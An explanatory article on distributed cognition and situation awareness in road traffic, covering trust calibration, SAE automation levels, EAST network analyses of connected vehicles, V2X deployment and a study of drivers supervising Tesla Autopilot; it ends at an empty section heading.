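# Distributed cognition on the road: how awareness, trust and responsibility are divided between drivers, automated vehicles and infrastructure

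## What distributed cognition, situation awareness and trust mean in driving

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and artifacts, not only a single person, can remember, perceive and decide. Cognitive scientists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s from studies of ship navigation and airline cockpits. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have since applied it to roads, where drivers, vehicles, signs, sensors and control rooms each hold part of the information that traffic depends on. A car that does some or all of the driving changes how this information is divided and raises questions about how far a driver should trust the car, who has to watch the road, and who is responsible for a crash.

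### How a cockpit remembers its landing speeds

The standard example of distributed cognition is Edwin Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), which describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, handle the speeds they need for landing. An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight, so as the aircraft slows, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps in stages to avoid stalling (losing lift). Each stage has its own minimum safe speed. These minimums and the target landing speed depend on the aircraft's weight that day, and an error in any of them can cause a fatal accident.

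The crew begins 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and turns to the matching page in a booklet of speed cards, which usually has one page for every 2,000 pounds. In Hutchins's illustration, the display shows 121,600 pounds and the pilot picks the card for 122,000. That card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with 15 degrees of flap, and a landing speed of 128 knots with full flap. Because each card lists the speeds for its weight, a pilot who picks the right card gets the right speeds without calculating them. The crew then posts the card where both pilots can see it.

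Next, the pilot not flying calls the speeds aloud, the pilot flying reads them back, and each slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, to those values on the rim of their own airspeed indicator. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft starts to slow. As the needle approaches the first bug, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks that the speed is right for it and moves the lever. During a checklist on the final approach, both pilots compare their bugs with each other's and with the card. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out something like "five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the aircraft is four knots above the target speed and descending at 700 feet per minute. This lets the pilot flying hear the speed while looking at other things.

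Pilots also use the equipment in ways nobody designed. An orange pointer marks the target speed, and its base happens to cover about ten knots of the scale. A pilot can check that the aircraft is within five knots of the target just by seeing whether the needle points at any part of the base. The engineer who specified the same instrument for two Boeing jets told Hutchins that the specifications did not fix the width of the base.

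Hutchins calls the whole process the cockpit's memory, because the crew creates a record, keeps it, and later acts on it. The pilots may remember the speeds too, but much of the work is reading and comparing marks. He therefore objects to the usual description of the bugs as memory aids: "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds." The bugs improve the cockpit's memory without improving the pilot's. Once they are set, the pilot judges whether two pointers are close together, which is a different and easier task than recalling a number, reading a scale and comparing the two.

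Hutchins studies the cockpit rather than the pilot mainly because even a complete theory of individual memory would leave most of this process unexplained. The cockpit is also easier to observe, since anyone in it can see the cards and dials and hear the spoken numbers, while a psychologist has to infer what goes on in a pilot's head. Hutchins had flown as an observer on more than 100 airline flights, but his account is simplified and follows an airline's operations manual. It demonstrates a way of describing work and does not test one crew arrangement against another.

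### The same idea on an ordinary drive

Unlike a cockpit crew, drivers on a highway are strangers who never run a checklist together, yet information still passes between people and devices. *Distributed Cognition on the road*, by Banks, Stanton and colleagues, extends the study of distributed cognition from cockpits and command teams to the whole road network. In the paper, an agent is any person or device that can receive, hold and share information. Agents include drivers, vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, roadside equipment, control-room staff, and outside bodies such as radio stations and the emergency services.

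Suppose a truck has broken down just past a bend, a crew has closed the right lane with cones, and a driver is approaching in a car with no automation. Induction loops, which are wire coils under the road surface, have detected a growing number of slow vehicles, but their counts don't show the cause. A roadside camera shows the truck. An operator in the traffic management center has both the counts and the camera picture, and so knows which lane is closed and how far back the queue reaches. The operator may also have heard from the emergency services how long the closure will last, but cannot know that this driver is in the right lane with a van close alongside.

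The operator puts a message on an electronic sign upstream of the bend, and a radio station repeats the news. Drivers at the back of the queue know exactly where it begins, and their brake lights show this to drivers behind them, even if they don't intend it. The approaching driver knows her own speed, her exit and the gap in her mirror, and she learns about the closed lane before she can see the cones. She never learns why the lane is closed, but she doesn't need to know that to merge safely.

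These pieces of information last for different lengths of time, as they do in the cockpit. A fixed road sign lasts for years, like the booklet of speed cards. The message on the electronic sign applies to one closure, as the bugs apply to one approach. A brake light, like a callout, is useless to anyone who isn't paying attention at that moment. Any of the links can also fail. If the operator leaves the message up after the lane reopens, drivers who pass it may take the next warning less seriously. Banks and colleagues map such links with Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a method that describes a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information.

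### Situation awareness in one person and across a system

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is about to happen. This definition follows the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 model, which has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. At the lane closure, the driver perceives the lit sign and the brake lights, comprehends that her lane is about to end, and projects that the van will still be beside her when it does unless one of them changes speed. Awareness can fail at any level. A driver may miss the sign, see it but think it refers to the exit lane, or understand it but misjudge how soon they will reach the queue.

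Endsley's levels describe what one person knows. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), apply them to a system, and their first example is a fire crew. A handheld gas analyzer senses toxic gas, compares the concentration with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter, judges the concentration dangerous and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the whole crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. This happens without the commander seeing the reading or anyone explaining the danger.

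Stanton and colleagues define distributed situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In plainer words, it is the information that a task calls on at a given moment, wherever in the system that information happens to be. They propose six tenets:

1. People and devices both hold situation awareness. For a device they mean this in a limited sense: it holds information that is relevant to the situation, as the analyzer holds the gas level.
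2. Different agents have different views of the same scene.
3. Whether one agent's awareness overlaps with another's depends on their goals. The analyzer is there to detect gas, the firefighter has to judge the danger, and the commander has to choose a response for the crew.
4. Agents can communicate through behavior and custom as well as words, which can cause trouble for newcomers. The pause in the doorway was a message to someone who knew how to take it. On the road, a flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead" or "get out of the way".
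5. Situation awareness holds loosely coupled systems together. The analyzer, the firefighter and the commander act as one system because each is aware, in its own way, of the same gas.
6. One agent may make up for a lapse in another. A firefighter who is unaware of the gas can learn of it from the analyzer, a colleague or the commander. A driver who has missed the sign can still get the warning from the brake lights ahead.

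The third tenet separates this theory from the more familiar idea of shared situation awareness, in which the members of a good team have a common picture of the situation. Stanton and colleagues regard complete sharing as unrealistic and not always desirable. Agents with different jobs need different information, but their pictures must be compatible. They add that agents can know who knows what, so each can tell where to get information it lacks. For a driver in an automated car, that would include knowing which hazards the car can detect and which she must detect herself.

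Stanton and colleagues developed the theory by observing naval officers in a simulator of a frigate's operations room. The officers sat side by side but talked mostly over headsets, and each watched the displays for their own part of the battle. The theory leaves out differences between individuals, which Stanton and colleagues think existing theories of individual awareness already handle well. Other researchers dispute that awareness can exist outside a person.

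### Trust, calibration and overreliance

One agent can make up for another's lapse only if someone is still paying attention, and that depends partly on trust. Hardly any driver can inspect the software that steers the car. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines both kinds of trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

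This definition treats trust as an attitude. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior when circumstances allow. Reliance is the behavior in this sequence. It often accompanies trust, but a driver may trust the steering system and still steer by hand because the stretch of road is too short to be worth switching it on. Workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance without any change in trust.

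Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See also distinguish the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A driver whose trust has poor resolution trusts a mediocre system and an excellent one about equally. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. A driver with highly specific trust might rely on the car to keep its following distance on a straight road but keep a foot over the brake in a curve.

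People form this attitude from information about what the automation does, how it works and what its designers built it for, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Someone who has commuted with the automation for a month without incident has plenty of evidence about its performance. But if she has never learned that the system works by tracking painted lane lines, or that its designers meant it only for highways, she may trust it just as much on a road where that trust is no longer justified.

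Overreliance is the behavior of leaving a task to automation that cannot safely do it alone. Lee and See call this "misuse", a term from earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. They call the opposite failure, rejecting automation that would have helped, "disuse". Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

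Overtrust can lead to overreliance, but a trusting temperament predicts overreliance poorly. In one experiment that Lee and See report, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest investigating whether trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

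### Who must watch the road at Levels 2, 3 and 4

What counts as overreliance depends on how much of the driving a car leaves to its driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies the usual terms for this, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive everywhere and in all conditions a human driver could manage). Three of these levels matter most for how attention is divided between driver and car.

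| | Partial automation (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) | High automation (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Steers and controls speed | Does all the driving in set conditions | Does all the driving within set limits |
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | The system | The system |
| What the person in the driver's seat must do | Supervise, and step in without waiting for an alert | Stay ready, and take over when the car asks or plainly breaks down | Nothing; that person is a passenger, and the seat may be empty |
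| Who deals with a failure | The driver | The driver, after a takeover request or an obvious fault | The system, which can bring the car to a safe stop |

Level 3 automation requires the driver to be receptive to alerts but, unlike Level 2, not to monitor the road. SAE International illustrates receptivity with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without monitoring it. A Level 3 driver may stop watching traffic but must be able to notice a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control, and respond in good time. The driver must also notice a fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst tire. A Level 2 system cannot recognize some events and may give no warning of them, so the driver must already be looking for them. Supervising still allows the brief glances away that all drivers take to scan a sign or tune the radio.

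A Level 4 car may still need human help. A highway system nearing the end of the stretch where it is permitted to operate can prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, but if that person is asleep, the car stops by itself. A car in driverless operation, where nobody on board is expected to drive, can request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere. If the car has stopped for a large object in its lane, the remote assistant can see through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instruct the car to proceed, but the car still does the driving.

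The levels describe how roles are divided, not how good a feature is, and the manufacturer decides which division a feature has. A Level 4 shuttle on a fenced track may need far less technical ability than a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. The definitions may change, since the international standards body ISO publishes an equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and had marked it for revision by October 2025.

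### Causal responsibility, duty and liability

"Responsibility" has at least three senses in discussions of crashes: causal responsibility (who or what caused the crash), duty (whose job it was to prevent it) and liability (who must answer for it in law).

In a version of the lane closure example with a partially automated car, the control-room operator forgets to switch on the sign, the driver is reading a text message, and the car steers into the cones and injures a worker. The blank sign, the driver's inattention and the car's steering all helped to cause the injury. The operator had a duty to warn and the driver had a duty to watch. The car had no duties, although the company that designed it does. Liability is a separate question and depends on local law. A prosecutor might charge the driver, an insurer might pay the worker, and the highway authority might or might not have to contribute.

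Neglecting a duty, causing harm and being liable can each occur without the others. A driver who looks at her phone for ten seconds on an empty road has neglected a duty but caused no harm. A driver whose well-kept tire bursts without warning may cause a collision even though he did everything required of him. An employer can be liable for a crash that an employee caused.

SAE International's standard only partly addresses duty. It defines each role by the system's design rather than by what people do, so a driver who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver". The standard also states that it is descriptive, not normative, and that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. A car's automation level therefore indicates what its maker expects of the person in the driver's seat. Legislators and courts decide whether that person has a legal duty to meet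 that expectation, and who pays if he or she does not.

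## A network model of the road, with and without connected vehicles

Banks and colleagues map the road system twice to work out what changes once vehicles can exchange radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment. One network contains ordinary vehicles, and the other contains "connected and autonomous vehicles". A car can have either of these features without the other. A connected car sends and receives messages, and an autonomous car does some or all of its own driving.

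### Three networks and 21 agents

EAST, the method behind these maps, has three networks, each drawn as points (nodes) joined by lines (links). In the task network, the nodes are jobs the system has to do, and a link joins two jobs when one depends on the other or leads to it. In the social network, the nodes are agents and the links are communications. These include headlight flashes, traffic bulletins, dashboard messages, and exchanges that no road user notices, such as when control-center software changes the traffic lights in response to vehicle counts. In the information network, the nodes are items of knowledge such as "signage" or "hazard type". Analysts usually build this network from what people say as they work, and link items that come up in the same sentence.

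An analyst can then lay the networks over one another. For a task such as warning drivers about a queue, the combined diagram shows which agents take part and what information each one needs.

Banks and colleagues took their agents from earlier research on traffic control rooms and automated driving. They put 21 of them into three groups:

- **Road environment:** drivers, passengers, several kinds of vehicle, roadside equipment, pedestrians and cyclists.
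- **Traffic management centers:** the operator, the software that controls the cameras, the software that collects vehicle counts, the police staff who watch the cameras, and engineers.
- **External agencies:** radio stations, information providers such as the weather service, other transport control centers, emergency services control centers, and services that distribute traffic data.

Their published list has only 20 entries. It omits the engineers, who appear in the social network and would bring the total to 21. For the social network, Banks and colleagues merge the 11 road-environment agents into three (drivers, vehicles and roadside equipment), leaving 13 agents in all. They group pedestrians and cyclists with traffic lights and cameras under roadside equipment, so the model has no separate node for a pedestrian who catches a driver's eye before crossing.

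Four experts from a large car manufacturer and the Human Factors Research Group at the University of Nottingham, with a combined 18 years of experience in driving automation, checked the simplified social networks. The check was limited because two of the paper's four authors belong to the same Nottingham group, the experts' stated experience is in automated driving rather than traffic control, and Banks and colleagues do not report what the experts changed or disagreed about.

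### Density, diameter and sociometric status

Three measures summarize the shape of a network. Density is the share of possible links that exist, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Diameter is the number of steps between the two agents that are farthest apart, going by the shortest route. Sociometric status measures how prominent one agent is, by counting the links that it sends and receives and dividing by the number of other agents:

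status of agent *i* = Σ (xⱼᵢ + xᵢⱼ) / (g − 1)

Here xⱼᵢ is the number of communications from agent *j* to agent *i*, xᵢⱼ is the number from *i* to *j*, and *g* is the number of agents.

The earlier lane-closure example can be modelled as four agents (camera, operator, sign and driver) joined by three one-way links, from camera to operator, operator to sign, and sign to driver. Each agent could send to three others, so 12 links are possible and the density is 3/12, or 0.25. The diameter is 3, the number of steps from camera to driver. The driver receives one link and sends none, so her status is 1/3, or 0.33. The operator receives one and sends one, for a status of 2/3, or 0.67.

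If the operator can also send a message directly to the driver's dashboard, the density rises to 4/12, or 0.33, and the diameter falls to 2. The driver's status doubles to 0.67, and the operator's rises to 1.00. This one extra link changes all three measures, but none of them depends on whether the driver reads the message.

The formula for density that Banks and colleagues print is slightly different from the one used here:

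density = 2e / n(n − 1)

In this formula, *e* is the number of links and *n* the number of nodes. The social network has directed links, since a radio station can inform drivers without receiving anything back, so 13 agents have 13 × 12 = 156 possible links. The 2 is correct only for links without direction, where 13 agents form 78 pairs. The published results match the formula without the 2. For ordinary vehicles, Banks and colleagues report 43 links and a density of 0.28, which is 43/156, while their printed formula would give 0.55.

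### What changes when the vehicles are connected

Connecting the vehicles raises the social network's density from 0.28 to 0.37 and reduces its diameter from 5 to 4. Eight of the 13 agents matter most for the comparison. Multiplying an agent's status score by 12, the number of other agents, gives its number of links.

| Agent | Status with ordinary vehicles | Status with connected vehicles | Links implied |
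|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.83 | 1.67 | 10 → 20 |
| Control-room operator | 1.17 | 1.17 | 14 → 14 |
| Drivers | 0.67 | 1.00 | 8 → 12 |
| Roadside equipment | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6 → 12 |
| Emergency services control centers | 0.67 | 0.83 | 8 → 10 |
| Vehicle-count software | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6 → 8 |
| Other transport control centers | 0.42 | 0.58 | 5 → 7 |
| Information providers | 0.25 | 0.42 | 3 → 5 |

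The other five agents' scores do not change. Vehicles overtake the operator as the most prominent agent, but drivers gain links too. In this model, a driver in a connected car takes part in 50% more communications than a driver in an ordinary one, and drivers' share of the network's communications rises slightly, from 9.3% to 10.5%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if automation removed the driver from the system. The operator's share falls from 16.3% to 12.3% because other agents gain links and the operator does not.

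Banks and colleagues' figures for the connected network are inconsistent. They list 45 links, but 45/156 is 0.29, not the 0.37 they report. Their status scores imply 57 links, which does give 0.37. The 13 scores, each multiplied by 12, add up to 114, and this sum counts every link twice, once for its sender and once for its receiver. The same check on the ordinary network gives a sum of 86, or 43 links, as published.

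The 45 may be a mistake. Alternatively, the table may count distinct links while the scores give extra weight to some, since the bold lines in the published diagram stand for "new and strengthened links". Banks and colleagues do not explain the gap, which affects how large the change looks. A total of 45 would mean that connection adds two links, while 57 would mean that it adds 14, an increase of a third.

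The task network has 19 tasks, a diameter of 6 and a density of 0.2. With ordinary vehicles, most tasks are done by only one group of agents. Banks and colleagues count 14 out of 20, although their diagram has 19 tasks. With connected vehicles, the number of tasks done by only one group roughly halves, because an automated vehicle can do what a driver does.

Some of this sharing comes from how Banks and colleagues drew the diagrams. The connected version adds separate labels for vehicles and for drivers who monitor automation, so a single driving task can carry three labels. The labels also cover different cars on the same road. If one driver steers by hand while the car behind steers itself, the diagram shows them sharing a task, although neither helps the other. Banks and colleagues also assume that the basic tasks stay the same in both networks, which leaves little room for work that automation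 creates, such as answering a takeover request.

With connected vehicles, the information network grows from 53 items to 71, and its links from 119 to 185. Its density falls from 0.043 to 0.037 (both round to 0.04), so the items are slightly less tightly linked. "Connective functionality" becomes the most prominent item. "System mode" and "feedback" enter the top ten, while "time of occurrence", "traffic management" and "complexity" drop out. System mode can include whether the car is steering and whether the driver must watch the road, questions that do not arise in a car without automation.

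### Breaking links to predict failures

These networks describe a system in which every link works. *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (Stanton and Harvey, 2017) uses the same diagrams to predict failures by removing links one at a time. Stanton and Harvey start from the idea that accidents in complex systems come mainly from information failing to reach an agent or a task, rather than from "human error". One of their examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left harbor in 1987 without anyone telling the crew on the bridge whether the bow doors were closed, and then capsized.

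Their case study is a Royal Navy exercise in which a Hawk jet flies low over the sea to imitate a missile, so that a frigate's crew can practice detecting one. An expert on the exercise helped them build a social network of seven agents and 19 links, a task network of ten tasks and 12 links, and an information network of 25 items. For each social or task link, they used the combined diagram to list the information that should pass along it. They then recorded the risk if each item failed to arrive and proposed a remedy. They did not break links in the information network, because they hold that information fails only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on.

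Breaking the 31 social and task links produced 137 risks. One link runs from the pilot to the duty holder, the officer accountable for risks to life. If the pilot does not report a near miss, the duty holder cannot take it into account. The expert confirmed that pilots differ in what they think worth reporting. The analysis also found that raising the jet's minimum altitude protects the pilot but leaves the frigate's crew less prepared for an attack, because they train against a target that flies higher than a real missile would.

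Applied to the lane closure, with a radio transmitter added at the roadside, the method would produce entries like these:

| Broken link | Information lost | Possible result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to operator | Which lane the truck blocks | The operator knows of the queue from the vehicle counts but cannot tell drivers which way to merge | Get the lane from the road crew or the emergency services |
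| Operator to roadside transmitter | That the right lane is closed | The electronic sign carries a warning but dashboards do not | Sound an alarm in the control room when the two differ |
| Roadside transmitter to car | That the right lane is closed | A driver used to dashboard warnings assumes that the road is clear | Display a notice when the car has lost contact |
| Car to driver | That the steering system has switched off | The driver waits for the car to steer around the cones | Give an alert that the driver can both hear and feel |

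The third entry describes a hazard that arises only once the car is connected, because a driver who has never received dashboard warnings does not read anything into their absence. Banks and colleagues similarly write that failures in a connected network are likely to have large knock-on effects, especially if people have become accustomed to the technology. A loss of mobile coverage, for example, could make the flow of information intermittent. They suggest the broken-links method for future work but do not apply it to their road network.

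In *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, Stanton (2023) uses broken links to look forward and "broken nodes" to look back at accidents. The RAC Foundation has published an EAST analysis of a collision between an Uber vehicle and a pedestrian.

Stanton and Harvey accept that no analyst can know whether a list of risks is complete, and their own list rests largely on one expert's account. They also broke one link at a time, whereas accidents usually involve several failures together. The method may also give different results when repeated. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested whether the broken-links method and two alternatives gave consistent results when an analyst repeated the work, and how accurate they were against a reference analysis. All three scored weak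 to moderate, with no statistically significant differences between them. The result carries some weight because Stanton, Walker and Salmon, who helped to develop EAST, were among those who reported it.

One of those alternatives, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for unsafe control actions rather than missing messages. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods on a hypothetical manual-handling job, and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis came out ahead of the broken-links method and the other two. A different analyst applied each method, so the differences could be due to the analysts rather than the methods. The broken-links method is therefore more useful for generating questions about a road system than for confirming that all its risks have been found.

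### What the link counts leave out

The connected road in the model is hypothetical. Banks and colleagues assumed that wireless technology would create certain links, added them to the network, and found that it became denser, with shorter routes. Their conclusion that connected vehicles appear "to improve network efficiency" follows largely from that assumption. The calculation helps identify which agents would gain links if the assumption were true, but it is not evidence that traffic would be safer or that warnings would arrive sooner.

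The model also cannot separate the effects of connection and automation, because it introduces both at once. A radio link gives drivers information about the road out of sight, while self-steering changes their job, and a car can have either without the other. The increase in drivers' status from 0.67 to 1.00 could come from either feature or from both.

A link also counts the same whatever its quality. A warning that is false, or that arrives after the driver has passed the cones, adds as much to the density as one that is true and arrives a mile earlier. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that messages may be late, inaccurate or incomplete, but their scores do not reflect this. The scores also do not measure trust, so a driver who ignores every dashboard message because last week's were wrong has the same status as a driver who heeds them all. The model can represent a channel through which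 a driver might learn what the automation can do, but not whether her trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's terms.

Which agents count as "key" also depends on the analyst's choices. Banks and colleagues mark drivers as key agents in both networks, and nearly all the agents they mark score above the average. Stanton and Harvey's stricter rule requires a key agent to score more than one standard deviation above the average. By that rule, only vehicles and the control-room operator qualify in either network. The stricter rule does not change the finding that drivers gain links, but under it they no longer count among the most important agents.

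Finally, the model represents all vehicles as one node, so the link between "vehicles" and "roadside equipment" looks the same whether every car has a radio or only one in a hundred does. On roads in 2025 and 2026, the proportion was much closer to one in a hundred.

### Connected roads in 2025 and 2026

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of messages between vehicles and their surroundings. The part that involves roads and traffic signals is called vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I). A roadside unit, usually a radio at an intersection or beside a highway, broadcasts information such as when a light will change. An onboard unit in the vehicle receives it and can reply. Messages can also travel over the mobile-phone network, and a 2026 demonstration in Michigan combined the two routes, according to *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026), from the US Department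 of Transportation (USDOT).

USDOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Update* (2025) gives an initial, unverified count of 4,366 roadside units in operation and 6,449 planned, compared with 1,465 onboard units in operation. In these projects, operating roadside units outnumbered the vehicle units meant to communicate with them by about three to one. A year later, the department released a prototype map of deployments and was still validating the data, according to USDOT's *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026).

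Most of the planned links at the department's three main test sites, in Arizona, Texas and Utah, do not involve ordinary drivers. The sites proposed about 900 onboard units, of which only about 100 were for private cars, all in Texas. The rest were for buses, snowplows, emergency vehicles and other fleets, plus 75 to 100 bicycles. Common uses include giving buses a longer green light and clearing intersections for ambulances. Advance warning of work zones, which would help the driver in the lane closure example, was first on the department's list of planned uses in 2025 but was not among the top existing uses.

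Texas and Utah demonstrated their systems to USDOT in July and August 2026, and Arizona's demonstration was due later in the year. Some of the vehicles had radios built in by their manufacturers, and others had add-on units. During the Texas demonstration, heavy rain made it hard for drivers to see the traffic lights, but the equipment kept transmitting the state of the signals and warning of possible red-light violations, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026). This was a favorable case for V2I because the radio supplied information that drivers had trouble seeing for themselves. But the demonstration was short, USDOT both funded and described it, and it does not establish how drivers would respond to such warnings over months of commuting.

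American road authorities are also changing radio standards. Many older roadside units use dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), while the current rules favor a cellular-based standard called C-V2X. The two cannot exchange messages directly. Federal regulators plan to remove DSRC units from all licenses on December 14, 2026. A vehicle with only the older radio will then lose its link to the roadside, even if its equipment still works. An analyst who looks only at drivers and devices could easily miss this loss.

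China has gone further in building connections into new cars, although most still lack them. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* (范, 2026) reports that manufacturers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with C-V2X as standard equipment in China in the first half of 2026, 4.03% of the market. At that rate, two new cars meeting at random would both have the radio about once in 600 encounters. A warning from a roadside unit needs only one equipped car, and the country had more than 11,000 such units by early 2026. An executive at a company that sells the technology told 范 that some carmakers see little reason to pay for it because features such as large screens attract buyers more.

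Governments may remove that choice. A Chinese draft standard would require C-V2X in new commercial buses and trucks 25 months after it takes effect, and an unnamed industry source told 范 that officials had begun work on a broader requirement for vehicles. India has announced plans to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including motorcycles and scooters, from October 1, 2028. In Ireland, a project with €3.5 million of European Union funding would instead improve mobile coverage for connected vehicles, without putting a radio at every junction. Telecompaper's *3 Ireland, Vantage Towers support 5G Emerald Motorway Corridor project* describes 12 new mobile towers and 22 upgraded ones along three motorways.

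## Supervising a car that steers itself

Cars with a radio link to the roadside are still rare, but about 28% of the vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation, according to an industry estimate cited in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). The driver of a partially automated car has to watch it drive and correct its mistakes, often without a warning from the car. Experiments and one well-documented crash suggest that drivers do this less reliably than the Level 2 division of roles assumes, and that looking away is only part of the reason.

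### From driving to monitoring

In a 2017 analysis of driver roles, Banks and Stanton describe a shift from "driver driving" to "driver monitoring". In a third role, "driver not driving", the driver leaves the whole task to the car. At Level 2, a driver can safely switch between driving and monitoring, but "driver not driving" is dangerous because the car cannot handle every situation it will meet.

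| Moves to the car | Stays with the driver | New for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Steering within the lane | Watching the road and other road users | Knowing whether the system is on |
| Keeping speed and following distance | Choosing the route and deciding when to overtake or exit | Reading the system's display and answering its warnings |
| In some cars, changing lanes when the driver requests it | Avoiding a collision if the car does not | Predicting whether the car will react to a hazard, early enough to act if it won't |

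The car takes over the physical work but leaves most of the mental work to the driver. In an earlier distributed-cognition analysis, *Sub-systems on the road to vehicle automation*, Banks, Stanton and Harvey (2014) described such driving as "hands and feet free but not 'mind' free".

In principle, the driver and the car could complement each other. A car's sensors measure distances and closing speeds more accurately than a person can, while a person is better at judging what other drivers intend. In the lane-closure example, the car could measure the gap to the van, and the driver could guess from the van's hesitation that its driver means to let her in.

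This works only if the driver keeps watching. Banks and Stanton built EAST networks from an analysis of the driving task and from recordings of drivers describing what they were doing, then removed links from the networks. They found that even a momentary distraction could change the structure of the system dramatically. At the lane closure, the driver has to see the electronic sign, the brake lights ahead and the car's display, so reading a single text message can break all three links at once.

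### Twelve drivers on English roads

Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018), studied how drivers supervise a partially automated car in real traffic. Twelve people aged 20 to 49 each drove a Tesla Model S with an early version of Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. They drove for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, including the M40 and M42 motorways. All had some experience of driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance. The researchers explained the display and how to override the system, but gave no further training because Tesla's customers received none. They also reminded the drivers that they were responsible for safety whether Autopilot was on or off. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat, and four cameras recorded the drive.

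The researchers sorted what they saw on the video into themes and counted each kind of event:

| Event | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual warning to hold the wheel, after 60 seconds without hands on it | 20 | 11 |
| The same warning escalating to a tone, 15 seconds later | 7 | 5 |
| Warning to take over immediately | 2 | 2 |
| Collision warning | 1 | 1 |
| Driver mistaken about whether Autopilot was on | 5 | 4 |
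| Driver deliberately testing the system's limits | 2 | 2 |
| Activity unrelated to driving, such as drinking coffee | 3 | 2 |

Only one driver kept their hands on the wheel throughout. Banks and colleagues put the total hands-free time at 21.75 minutes out of about eight hours, or 4.5%. That percentage almost certainly understates how much of the automated driving was hands-free. Twenty spells of 60 seconds plus seven extensions of 15 seconds come to exactly 21.75 minutes, so the total appears to leave out every spell too short to trigger a warning. The eight hours also include manual driving, because the researchers recorded the video for a study of how drivers hand over and resume control, in which they prompted drivers to do each.

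Drivers' mistakes about whether Autopilot was on are more worrying than the time they spent hands-free. In all five cases, the driver thought it was on when it was off. One driver approached an exit, signaled, and wondered aloud whether the car would take it, with both hands hovering near the wheel. A slight touch then switched Autopilot off, but the driver didn't notice and kept both hands off the wheel, so for a few seconds neither the driver nor the car was steering. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold again and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

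Autopilot's check for hands makes this mistake easier to make. Drivers show that they are holding the wheel by applying a little force to it, but too much force turns the system off. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), one Autopilot user describes how hard it can be to prove that their hands are on the wheel without accidentally turning Autopilot off.

A driver who is watching the road can still lose track of which mode the car is in. Another driver in the Warwickshire study let go of the wheel as soon as Autopilot came on and seemed relaxed and attentive to the traffic. The driver missed the visual warning, looked confused when the tone sounded, and took hold of the wheel only after the safety driver intervened, 77 seconds after letting go. Banks and colleagues suggest that Autopilot may improve awareness of the world outside the car while reducing awareness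 of the system itself. They could not test this properly because they did not track the drivers' eyes.

The only collision warning, by contrast, was a false alarm that lowered the driver's trust. Autopilot reacted to a car waiting in a separate turning lane, which a human driver would not have considered a hazard. The driver, whose hands were already on the wheel, overrode the system and didn't use it again for the rest of the trip, an example of what Lee and See call disuse.

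Banks and colleagues conclude that designers should stop asking drivers to monitor the car, and should either leave them in control of steering or speed or give them no part in driving, as at Level 4. Twelve short drives are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The study did not include a comparison with manual driving, when people also drink coffee, and the presence of a safety driver may have made people more careful or less. Its firmest finding is that alert people who knew researchers were filming them still lost track of the car's mode within 40 minutes.

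### The Williston crash and the perceptual cycle

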